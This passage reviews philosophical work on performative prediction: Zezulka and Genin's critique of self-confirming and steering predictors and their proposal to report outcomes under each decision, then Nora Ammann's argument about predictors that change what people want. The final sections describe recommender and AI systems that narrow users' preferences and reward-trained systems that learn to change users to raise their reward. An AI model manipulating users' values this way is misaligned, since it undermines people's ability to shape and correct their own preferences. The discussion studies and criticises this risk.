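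Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, object to both views where predictions help officials to allocate something, such as hospital beds or job training. They argue against self-confirming predictions using the example of pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients used to go straight into intensive care and so died less often, which led a model to rate them as low risk. If doctors used the model to decide whom to admit, they would send these patients home, and many would die. A modeller who wants the prediction to come true would have to predict a middling risk, so that patients get middling care and have the predicted results. The prediction would be accurate, but only because the patients got worse care than before.

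Under a familiar principle in the philosophy of science, researchers should weigh the consequences of their possible errors. Zezulka and Genin point out that this principle does not help with self-confirming predictions, because they contain no error.

Their case against steering uses an invented employment office whose caseworkers give training places to people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. The modellers want to narrow the gap between men and women, so they label more women as moderate risks. This works until the caseworkers notice that the labels have shifted, suspect that the model understates risks, and begin giving places only to people labelled low risk, who are more often men. In the terms of performative prediction, trying to exploit the distribution map has changed it. Optimal steering also requires someone to settle the goal in advance, but officials may need the predictions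 to debate what the goal should be.

### Predicting the result of each decision

Zezulka and Genin propose that modellers predict what would happen under each available decision and leave the choice to others. The problem, they argue, is that ordinary forecasts are ambiguous. "This patient is at low risk" may mean low risk whatever the doctor does, or low risk if she gives the care that similar patients have received. The asthmatic patients are at low risk only with that care, so a doctor who assumes the first meaning sends them home.

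The bank would receive two predictions, a 10% risk of default at the normal rate and a 99% risk at the high rate, and both are correct whichever rate it charges. A regulator and a lender with different aims could use the same pair of predictions to argue about the decision, which they couldn't do with a single forecast tuned to one side's aims. In an earlier study of Swiss records that Zezulka and Genin cite as their own, such estimates showed that training helped high-risk workers most, although caseworkers had been less likely to give them the most effective programmes. Favouring these workers would have narrowed the gender gap without raising average long-term unemployment, so people who cared about efficiency had no reason to disagree with people who cared about need.

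The proposal resembles both Kim and Perdomo's omnipredictor and LawZero's separation of the estimator from the program that decides what to announce. All three need evidence about decisions that the records may not cover, and the effect of a decision nobody has tried is especially hard to estimate.

Zezulka and Genin also assume that announcing the two numbers doesn't change either of them. This assumption is reasonable when an official receives a prediction about one person and others carry out the treatment. It fails when people react to the announcement, as in a bank run or the cooperation game. A forecaster could then publish several scenarios, but Góis and colleagues warn that people may ignore such a complicated message. Even honestly reported numbers don't guarantee a good decision, because a lender who profits from defaults could use them to target people likely to default.

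### Predictors that change what people want

Judging a predictor by people's welfare usually means judging it by what they want, which the predictor may also change. Nora Ammann argues in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* that recommender systems already change what people want, and that more capable AI systems could do so more deeply. For example, an assistant that guesses what its user wants for dinner can be right more often if the user comes to want a burger and fries every time. Ammann considers a change of values illegitimate if it weakens people's ability to determine and correct the course of the change themselves. She thinks that commercial pressure to predict behaviour will push values towards the simple and uniform. This can happen without anyone intending it. Once the user always wants a burger and fries, predicting that meal is stable,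 and the user would say that they were satisfied.

A commenter on Ammann's post objects that most recommender systems choose whatever the user is most likely to click next, so they have no incentive to make the user predictable later. Clickbait may even make users less predictable. The commenter considers growing uniformity an accidental side effect and sees a greater danger in systems trained to maximize a reward over many interactions, which can learn to change users to increase that reward. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that whether the incentive exists depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A company that profits from predictable customers can adjust its recommender to make them more predictable, even if the recommender itself only optimizes for the next click.

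The commenter proposes limiting an AI system's influence on people by judging its actions against the preferences they would have had without it. The diner would still have wanted some variety, so narrowing their taste would count as a loss even if they no longer minded. But the rule would also discourage the system from introducing them to a cuisine they would come to love, and applying it would require estimating what they would have wanted without the system.
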